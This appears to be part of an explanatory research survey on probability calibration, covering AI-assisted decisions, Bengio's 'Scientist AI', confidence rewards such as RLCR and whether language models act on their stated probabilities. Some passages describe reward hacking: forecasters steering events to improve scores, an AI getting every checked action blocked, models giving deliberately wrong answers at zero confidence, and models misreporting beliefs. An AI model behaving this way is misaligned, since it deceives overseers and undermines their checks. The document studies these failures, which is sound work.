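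In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that infinitely many such cases exist, even if the model's forecast equals the true conditional probability given its own inputs. They call users rational if a higher confidence value, either the model's or their own, never makes them less willing to act. This reasonably describes how people use a forecast, but someone who had the table above would have good reason to act differently.

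Their remedy is to calibrate the forecasts separately at each level of the user's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, patients who were at 0.4 now get a forecast of 0 or 0.8, depending on the doctor's impression, and the rest stay at 0.6. The doctor can then apply the 2/3 threshold directly. The system has to record the doctor's impression before showing the forecast, and it needs enough past cases at each level of confidence.

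One study examined 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks, including dating paintings and detecting sarcasm. Seeing the model's confidence improved people's AUC on every task, but the assisted people beat the model alone only at recognising cities, where their own confidence conflicted least with the model's. On the paintings, people had an AUC of 72.7 percent alone and 82.0 percent with help, while the model had 86.7 percent. Because there were only four tasks and they differed in many ways, this is weak evidence that less conflict caused the better result on cities.

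*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a randomly picked card was red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI's probability and could change their guess. The experimenters varied how much the AI's confidence conflicted with the participants' own by biasing which cards participants saw. When their first guess was wrong, participants in the groups with less conflict ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

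That comparison also changed the evidence people started with, so the conflict in confidence may not explain the whole difference. A cleaner test kept the card selection the same and recalibrated the AI's probabilities using earlier participants' confidence. Recalibration seems to help, but the measured benefit was small, an increase of about two percentage points in the rate of best guesses. The evidence for an improvement was strong when the first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

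Helping users learn can be another reason to change the display. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people practised making probability judgements with an AI that was about 94 percent accurate, then took a test without it. The experimenters displayed the same AI's predictions in three ways. They concluded that the display that best describes the AI's certainty is not necessarily the best for teaching people to judge probabilities themselves.

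### A forecaster without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to apply the separation of prediction from action to very capable AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. Its intended uses include scientific research, checking the actions that other AI systems propose, and helping people build more advanced AI safely.

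An AI that tries to get the best realised score has a reason to influence events, even if its only output is a probability. Earlier writers called a similar design an "oracle AI", and Oesterheld and colleagues present their results partly as a warning about it. Bengio and colleagues propose reducing this risk by using a fixed training objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world, or by restricting the system to counterfactual questions.

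Under the fixed objective, training scores the AI only on outcomes that its answers could not have affected, so it cannot improve its score by steering events. People can later act on its forecasts without undermining this safety argument, as long as developers keep the forecasts' influence on outcomes out of every later stage of selection. Suppose developers try out two versions on the petrol shortage, one that reports 0.4 and one that reports 0, and keep the version with the better (lower) score after deployment. They would keep the second, which scores 0.20 against the first's 0.24, and would unintentionally have selected for manipulation. If they instead scored both on the outcomes that followed the honest forecast, the first would score 0.24 and the second 0.40.

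Whether the answers are accurate and useful depends much more on how they influence events. Even for an AI with no goals, the bank run would still have three self-consistent forecasts, and the AI's answer could affect whether the bank survives. Retraining the AI on the results of its own advice could also produce the hospital's mistake, where a calibrated forecast keeps patients from a treatment that would help them.

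A counterfactual question, such as how likely a shortage would be if nobody saw the forecast, has a definite answer, but publishing that answer may change the probability. If the probability is 0.3 without a forecast and publishing 0.3 raises it to 0.35, the published forecast is too low, so someone still has to work out the effect of publication. A forecaster without goals can also be part of a system that pursues them, because users could ask which of a thousand plans is most likely to achieve their aims and then carry it out.

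Prediction is hardest to separate from decision when forecasts are used to check other AI systems' actions. Suppose a rule blocks any action whose predicted probability of serious harm is above a threshold. The forecasts then determine which outcomes are observed. If blocked actions add zero to the total Brier score, an AI trained to minimise that total could get a perfect score by having every action blocked. A fixed training objective removes that incentive, but the forecasts for blocked actions remain untested. Testing them directly would mean allowing some of those actions, as in Chen and colleagues' decision markets. That may be acceptable when the worst result is a lost file. For potentially catastrophic actions, the evidence would have to come from simulations or from similar but less dangerous actions.

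## Training language models to state calibrated probabilities

Checking an AI system's actions against forecasts of harm only works if the forecasts are good. If they come from a language model, it matters which number someone takes as the model's probability, because there are at least three candidates:

- **Token probability.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" are already a forecast.
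- **Sample frequency.** An open question has many wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Someone can ask the question 50 times and count how many replies mean Paris.
- **Stated confidence.** The model writes "90 percent" or "very likely" in its reply. This is the only one of the three that most users see.

In each case, the event being predicted is now that the answer is correct. The three numbers can differ. For example, a model might answer "Paris" in 35 of 50 replies, or 70 percent, but state 95 percent confidence every time.

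Token probabilities also become less informative when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so its tokens get probabilities near 1 even if the reasoning is wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36 for the token probabilities of a model that was right 63 percent of the time.

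### Before and after post-training

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. The model learns to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning), and reinforcement learning rewards replies that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that pretrained models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found the same for its pretrained model, but calibration was worse after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggests a reason for the difference. Pretraining minimises log loss, so if rescaling a model's probabilities would lower that loss, training tends to adjust them. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, which may not penalise miscalibration.

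These early results covered questions that one token can answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains when the frequencies of a model's sampled answers should also be calibrated for open-ended questions. It builds on the finding by Błasiok and colleagues that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its forecasts would lower its loss.

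Suppose that on certain questions, a base model gives its most common answer in 70 percent of samples, but that answer is right for only 60 percent of the questions. Making every wording of the answer less likely would lower the log loss, so pretraining should already have made this change if it was easy to learn. But the model generates one token at a time. To make an answer such as "Paris" less likely in every wording, it has to adjust the probabilities of the first token, which requires an estimate of how likely it is to end up answering "Paris".

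Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect a base model to be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't predict the correct answer. They prove the link between calibration and loss but have only partial proofs for the rest of the argument.

Their evidence comes from more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They drew 50 replies to each question and used text-matching rules or another language model to group replies with the same meaning. The results largely matched three predictions:

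- Base models that answered immediately were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size and whether they replied in a word or a sentence.
- Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, while a version with further training on preferences did not.
- Base models that reasoned in writing were miscalibrated on mathematics, because they could not predict the answer before working it out.

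In the last case the models were underconfident. On simple word problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples reached a different one. For those problems, the researchers also trained a small add-on to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question. Calibration tended to be worse where the add-on predicted less accurately, as the theory predicts.

### Open models in 2026

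*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It measured their confidence in all four options of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. "P(True)" is the probability a model assigns to the token "true" when asked whether a given option is correct. The table shows averages over the six models.

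| Version | Accuracy (percent) | ECE, token probability | ECE, P(True) | ECE, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

Post-training raised accuracy but worsened calibration by every measure. The chat format, which divides text into user and assistant turns, accounted for much less of the decline in calibration.

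Stated percentages look far worse than token probabilities here, but in 2023 Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated in post-trained models. The design of the test explains at least some of the difference. Token probabilities for the four options can't add up to more than 1, so they average at most 25 percent, which is also the share of options that are correct. Percentages stated separately for each option have no such limit. A model that stated 90 percent for every option would have an ECE of 0.65.

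The same researchers found that models gave higher confidence to an answer in the assistant's turn than to the same answer in the user's turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings such as "high". They suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence. This lowered the average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, but three quarters of the options in the test were wrong, so almost any change that lowered confidence overall would have reduced the ECE.

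Stated confidence also varies too little. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Stated confidence was below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of the replies, and it was high for wrong answers too.

A model's internal activations may already contain the information it needs to state better-calibrated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examined the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, a weighted sum of the activations had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly. Another weighted sum predicted the confidence the model would state, but the two sets of weights were almost unrelated. Miao and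 Ungar then used the first sum to estimate the model's accuracy on a question, and altered the activations so that the stated confidence matched the estimate. They report that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

These are all fairly small open models, so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

### Why rewarding correct answers teaches guessing

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" therefore scores the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right is worth making. A reply with a warning scores no higher than a confident one. Most tests of finished models use the same scoring. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining.

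OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 52 percent. The older model ranks first on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

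The proposed remedy is to choose a threshold t and tell the model about it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the answer has probability p of being correct, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. On the SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score higher than o4-mini at any threshold above about 0.04, assuming that neither model changed its answers.

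This is the decision threshold from earlier, with answering as the action. The question needs to state it because when a model should abstain depends on the penalty. With the threshold stated, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering whenever its probability of being right exceeds the threshold. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a later version of the research, includes the same scheme.

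Training can also cover every threshold at once. Suppose a model states a confidence q, and we count it as answering at every threshold below q and abstaining at the rest. Multiply each score by 2(1 − t), so that the penalties don't grow without limit, and average over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. The total is

1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

The reward is 1 point for being correct minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward of this form by averaging over thresholds, as the Brier score averages the regret of users with different cost ratios.

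### RLCR

Damani and colleagues use the same reward in a method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence q. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = z − (q − z)².

It may seem risky to mix the two goals, since a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The proof that this doesn't pay has two steps. First, take any answer with probability p of being correct. The choice of q doesn't affect the first term, and the Brier score is proper, so the best confidence is q = p. Second, substitute that confidence into the expected reward:

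p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. An answer with a 30 percent chance of being correct earns 0.09 on average, compared with 0 for deliberate nonsense.

The second step fails for log loss. With honest confidence, the expected reward becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.30 this is −0.31, so the model would score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. This remains true until p reaches about 0.65. Increasing the reward for correctness lowers that threshold but never eliminates it, because the log penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the honest confidence approaches 0, and no fixed reward can always offset it. A reward of 1 is enough with the Brier score because the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

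Damani and colleagues tested RLCR by training Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages. They removed one or both of the relevant passages from some examples so that the model would meet questions it could not answer from the text. The six other tasks in the table cover trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The separate classifier is a second language model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are correct.

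| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA (percent) | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks (percent) | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward alone, the ECE and the Brier score were both 0.37, the same as the error rate, as they would be for a model that always stated 100 percent confidence. RLCR cut the ECE to 0.03 and the Brier score to 0.21. Stating 62 percent for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.235, so most of the improvement came from removing general overconfidence. Telling right answers from wrong ones contributed less, though the AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.69.

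The ECE of 0.21 on the other tasks is lower than for any alternative in the table, but still too high to trust the stated confidence. On those tasks, the model also assigned confidences totaling more than 1 to contradictory answers. Training on mathematics gave a similar result. The ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics, with accuracy almost unchanged, and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other tasks.

Most of the benefit comes from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. On HotpotQA, asking the correctness-only model for an analysis lowered its ECE from 0.37 to just 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without an analysis.

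### Confidence reward hacking

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which other rewards are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They prove that honest confidence and the answer most likely to be correct are together a best strategy exactly when

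f′(c) = (1 − c)w(c) and g′(c) = −c·w(c), with w(c) never negative, and f(0) ≥ g(0).

The function w is the weight on each cost ratio from the earlier account of proper scores. The last condition means that, at zero confidence, the reward for a correct answer must be at least as high as the reward for a wrong one. RLCR meets this condition with equality, because f(0) and g(0) are both 0. Doubling the weight on the Brier score lowers f(0) to −1 and makes the expected reward for an honest answer negative whenever p is below 0.5.

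A reward that breaks this condition can train a model to give wrong answers with low stated confidence, which Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards on a version of HotpotQA with missing passages.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy (percent) | Accuracy, medium (percent) | Accuracy, hard (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
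| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the penalty was twice the Brier score, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model gives up where it is least likely to be right. Some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a harder set of mathematics problems, both this reward and the log-loss reward reduced accuracy to almost zero. Log loss did not cause this collapse when its weight was reduced to about 0.19, which makes giving up worthwhile only when the chance of being right is below about 1 in 75.

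A reward that meets the theorem's conditions can still give poor results, because the theorem describes the best possible strategy and training may not find it. A hybrid of the Brier score and log loss meets the conditions, but training with it cut accuracy on the easiest of those mathematics problems from 53 to 33 percent.

The choice among safe rewards also affects whether the remaining errors lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence generally produced less overconfident models, in line with the earlier comparison of log loss and the spherical score.

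### Conflicting results on stated confidence

The amount of accuracy lost with RLCR has varied between experiments. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics and compared RLCR with a reward for correctness alone. With RLCR, accuracy on mathematics fell from 59.5 to 52.1 percent for a version of Llama-8B that had learned from a larger reasoning model, from 56.9 to 54.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 66.6 to 66.0 percent for Qwen3-8B. Damani and colleagues had found a loss of only 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, using training problems from the same source but easier tests. The loss therefore seems to depend on the starting model and the test. Lee and Lee's method, which also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning and uses that to adjust the reward, recovered more than half of the Llama model's lost accuracy and had a lower ECE than RLCR.

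The evidence also conflicts on whether RLCR helps a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the ECE fell but the AUC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower. Lee and Lee, using the same model with different training problems, measured an AUC of 0.76 after RLCR and 0.66 after training with the correctness-only reward.

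Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the narrow range of confidences that the model states before training. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers the model produces, and they prove that the push towards a number is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose an answer has a 30 percent chance of being right, and the model states either 0.90 or 0.30. If it states 0.30 in only 2 percent of replies, the push towards 0.30 is about a thirteenth as strong as if it stated each number half the time.

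Their remedy is supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, using examples spread evenly over the range of confidences. The target confidence for each example is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the score for that particular answer, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The model learns confidence from all the examples but learns reasoning only from those with correct answers. This improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement-learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

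A third disagreement is over whether reasoning improves calibration. Damani and colleagues found that calibration improved when a model analyzed its uncertainty in writing, but Miao and Ungar found that it got worse when a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. Inside the model, the signals for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned when it only rated its confidence, and pointed in nearly opposite directions when it did both tasks. These findings could both hold if working through a solution makes a model more confident in it and listing possible mistakes afterwards makes it less confident. Neither study tested that explanation.

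### Training on preferences

Many developers also train models on comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two options. The standard method, called Bradley-Terry, gives option i a strength sᵢ and sets the probability that it beats option j to sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if the strengths are the language model's own probabilities for the outcomes of an action. The judge sees what happened and picks whichever of two described outcomes is closer to it.

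Suppose a ball rolls to the far left half the time and to the far right the other half, and a judge truthfully picks whichever of two descriptions is closer to where it went. "Middle" beats "left" whenever the ball goes right and beats "right" whenever it goes left, so it wins half of its comparisons with each. "Left" and "right" also win half of their comparisons with each other. The Bradley–Terry method therefore gives all three outcomes a probability of one third, although the ball never stops in the middle. More comparisons would not help, because this is the method's best fit to those win rates.

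Shi and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube past an object it must not touch. Each push has 12 possible outcomes, nine of them hazards. To get reference probabilities, they ran each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B until its hazard probabilities were accurate to within 2.4 percentage points on average, then trained it further on comparisons. An alternative method used the same comparisons but accounted for the judge's rule. In the table, a success scores 100 points, a hazard −300 and refusing to push 0. Where there are two figures, they come from two training runs.

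| Further training | Probability on outcomes that never occurred (percent) | Average score, old threshold | Average score, re-tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Bradley–Terry | 39.0, 43.1 | 10.3, 10.3 | 13.4, 13.1 |
| Using the judge's rule | 0.5, 0.6 | 13.4, 13.4 | 12.7, 13.3 |

The researchers had calculated in advance that the Bradley–Terry method would put 37.9 percent of the probability on outcomes that never occurred. It already put 33 percent there with only 16 comparisons per situation.

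The last two columns distinguish damage to calibration from damage to ranking. The old threshold allowed a push if its hazard probability was at most 0.23, which suited the original model. Bradley–Terry training inflated the hazard probabilities, so the robot wrongly refused about 13 percent of pushes, up from 1.7 percent. A higher threshold can restore the right decisions only if the inflated probabilities still rank pushes correctly by risk. Raising the threshold to between 0.42 and 0.46 recovered the loss, so most of the damage was to calibration. However, choosing the new threshold required the true outcome probabilities, which the comparisons were supposed to replace.

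The ranking was still somewhat damaged. When the model had to choose the best of several pushes in the same layout, with no threshold involved, it lost about 5 more points per decision after Bradley–Terry training than after the alternative.

The loss under the old threshold also depended on physically impossible outcomes, such as a cube that has fallen off the table but is still on it. After the researchers removed these outcomes, about 29 percentage points of probability were still misplaced, but the average loss fell to 0.6 points and was no longer clearly different from zero.

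The experiment tested only one small model on one simulated task. It also left out the reference model that common preference-training methods use to keep a model close to its starting point, so it doesn't show how far ordinary chat training moves a model's probabilities.

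## Whether language models act on the probabilities they state

A language model can state well-calibrated probabilities and then choose actions that don't depend on them. Anyone who uses stated probabilities to predict or check what an AI system will do needs to know how often this happens.

To test whether a language model acts on the probabilities it states, an experimenter first shows it the evidence about a case and asks for a probability, without mentioning actions or losses. In a new conversation, the experimenter gives the same evidence, adds the losses from a false alarm and from a miss, and asks for a probability and an action. Different losses can justify a different action, but they should not change the probability, because they are not evidence about the event. Researchers call the stated probability the model's "belief", without implying anything about what happens inside the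 model.

Suppose a model must decide whether to offer academic support to a student who has failed every course so far. From the evidence alone, it gives a probability of 0.60 that the student will drop out. The experimenter then says that needless support costs ten times as much as failing to help, which puts the decision threshold at 0.91. The model should therefore hold back. It could respond in four ways:

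| Stated probability | Action | Belief unchanged? | Action follows from stated belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Hold back | Yes | Yes |
| 0.60 | Offer support | Yes | No |
| 0.95 | Offer support | No | Yes |
| 0.95 | Hold back | No | No |

Someone who checked only the final action would accept the last response, where two errors cancel, and couldn't tell the second from the third.

### Small models and short answers

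In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as finance, medicine and equipment failure. They combined each case with five pairs of costs, which gave thresholds from 0.09 to 0.91, and with eight framings of the same decision, such as buying insurance or placing a bet.

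When the models gave only a probability and an action, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. Choosing actions at random would do so half the time. Larger models did barely better, but when three of them reasoned in writing, their error rate was only 5 to 8 percent. The poor results therefore reflect the short answers as well as the size of the models.

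The costs also changed the stated probabilities. Some of the change is noise, because a model rarely gives the same number twice. After allowing for that, the typical change was 0.16 to 0.24 with short answers and 0.10 to 0.27 when the models reasoned in writing or saw a worked example first, so neither approach reliably fixed the problem.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on examples that paired the model's own probability, measured from the evidence alone, with the action that followed from it under the stated costs. One version used short answers and another included the calculation.

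Short-answer training reduced contradictions in every model. The improvement carried over well to new subjects but less well to new framings. When training had left out a whole class of framings, such as both betting and trading, 16 to 43 percent of decisions still contradicted the stated probability. Training with the calculation worked better overall, and cut the error below 2 percent for three models on familiar framings. But on an unfamiliar class of framings, three models did worse than they had without any training when they reasoned in writing. The models seem to have learned partly the general rule and partly how to recognise particular layouts of costs.

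The pattern was the opposite for keeping the probability steady. With short-answer training, the probability moved at most 0.02 more under new framings, but two or three times as far on new subjects.

### Checking whether the costs are there

In half of the cases, the same study replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as how many minutes the intervention takes. The correct response in these cases is to state a probability, name the missing cost and decline to act. With short answers, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11 to 43 percent of cases.

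Short-answer training raised this to 85 percent for one model and at least 93 percent for the others, but these models' decisions still contradicted their stated probabilities in 12 to 27 percent of the cases with complete costs. Checking for missing costs and choosing an action in the same response seems to make the decision worse, so Yamin and colleagues built a routed system that splits these tasks between two fine-tuned models. The first checks whether the costs are complete. If they are, the second, fine-tuned only on complete cases, calculates the action.

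For five of the six models, the routed system gave a fully correct response in 88 to 99 percent of cases and beat every alternative. For the sixth, it was within two points of a single fine-tuned model. These figures somewhat overstate how well the system makes decisions, because half of the cases required no decision. A system that always detected missing costs but contradicted itself in 18 percent of complete cases would still score 91 percent. Each model had also been trained on six of the eight framings.

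### One belief behind sixteen answers

Stronger models are much better at acting on the probabilities they state. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models on three tasks: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 separate questions about each of 500 cases per task: three about how likely the event was and 13 that asked for a decision.

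They then tested whether a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, could account for all 16 answers to a case. For each yes/no decision, they assumed that

log odds of "yes" = α + β × (log odds of z), with β positive.

A higher z always makes "yes" more likely, and α and β determine where the model switches from "no" to "yes" and how sharply. After fitting α and β on some cases, Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from one set of answers and used it to predict the other answers.

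For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Asking these models for a probability is therefore a good way to predict their decisions, at least on tasks like these.

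A model that is told to act above a 10 percent probability but always waits for 30 percent is predictable, but it isn't following its instructions. Smolin and Wilder tested whether models follow instructed thresholds by expressing the same thresholds in three ways: directly, as cost ratios, and as bets. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they plotted, stayed closest to the instructed thresholds in all three forms. Weaker models used different thresholds for equivalent decisions and often required a higher probability before accepting a bet.

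They also found that a model's probability estimate depends partly on the reasoning it has just written. With two of the models, they sampled five pieces of reasoning about each case and asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This complicates any test in which the probability and the action come from separate conversations, because the model may have reached a different estimate before it acted. The problem doesn't affect the contradictions that Yamin and colleagues counted in small models, because both answers were in the same response.

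### Bets, diagnoses and triage

Earlier results looked worse. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities of future events and then let them bet at market odds. Going by a model's stated probabilities, the best bet is on the outcome that the model considers more likely than the market does. No model chose that outcome more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT-4o models usually chose the other one. Yet GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin.

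The models may have backed the outcome they considered more likely, even when it was overpriced. If a model's probability is 0.60 and the market's is 0.80, the best bet is "no". This mistake could not show up with the coin, because neither side is more likely. The market price is also new evidence, so this experiment changed more than the costs. But a model that moved its probability partway towards the price should have bet less on the same side, not switched sides.

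Pal and colleagues found moderately better consistency in two other tests. One measured whether models looked up answers they were unsure of, and the other measured whether they gave way to a user's challenge more often when their confidence was low. Across all the tests, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with task performance but only 0.17 with calibration. Seven models are too few to establish either figure, but good calibration did not guarantee that a model would act consistently.

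*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acts on its stated probabilities without needing to know how the model weighs different errors, which is often unknown. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of having a disease, diagnoses it in 40 of them, and those 40 turn out to be ill more often than the other 60. The diagnoses must then reflect information missing from the stated probability, because otherwise knowing the diagnosis would not help predict who is ill.

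All 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks failed this test, and recalibrating the probabilities did not help. The size of the failure varied by model and task. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the outcome by an average of about 5 or 6 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5, and 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. By task, the reduction was 16 percent for heart disease and 2 percent for fever in children. A second test checked whether higher probabilities made the models more likely to choose actions that suit a patient who is ill, and only one combination clearly failed. Passing both tests would still not prove that a model's reports are sincere, because a sophisticated enough model could misreport its belief and act consistently with the false report.

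Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested how six models respond to stated costs in emergency triage. They ran each model at three levels of reasoning on 1,248 versions of written patient cases. They then estimated the cost ratio that best explained each model's referrals, given its own probabilities, and compared it with the ratio in the instructions.

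GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the instructions closely over most of the range. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to the instructions when reasoning was off or at its minimum. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially when one error was described as 100 times as bad as the other. When the instructions omitted the relative severity of the errors, the implied ratio varied between models and even between reasoning levels of the same model, so a hospital that omits it doesn't know what threshold it is accepting.

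The study also re-examined ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had caught only 48 percent of emergencies in an earlier evaluation, with false alarms in about 10 percent of other cases. The model reportedly behind the service ranked the same cases very well, which suggests that much of the problem was the threshold for flagging an emergency. The threshold can't explain all of it, because the model's probabilities would have caught more emergencies at the same false-alarm rate. The evidence is also limited, because the 64 emergencies were 16 variants each of only four written cases.

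### Agents that act step by step

An agent may take a series of actions without ever expressing its beliefs about the current situation as numbers. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used its internal activations to estimate its beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and used its moves to infer how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value lost by taking the chosen move instead of the best one under those beliefs.

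The gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move immediately to 0.268 after it reasoned. The beliefs that the researchers could decode became less precise, so better knowledge of the grid doesn't seem to explain the improvement. However, the inferred values predicted only 29 percent of new moves before reasoning and 45 percent after, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four moves. The researchers also estimated the values separately for the two conditions, which makes the two gaps hard to compare.

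Some failures don't depend on these estimates. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway. These cases come from one model in one simple environment, so we can't infer from them how often agents do the same in realistic work.

### Coherence is not accuracy

A model that gives every patient a 5 percent risk and never acts when the threshold for action is 9 percent is coherent, no matter how many of the patients are ill. Similarly, the fine-tuning of small models used the models' own probabilities as targets, so it trained them to act on those probabilities without making them more accurate.

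Language models' stated beliefs about their own abilities are often wrong too. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that every model tested was overconfident about succeeding at tasks, and that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks.

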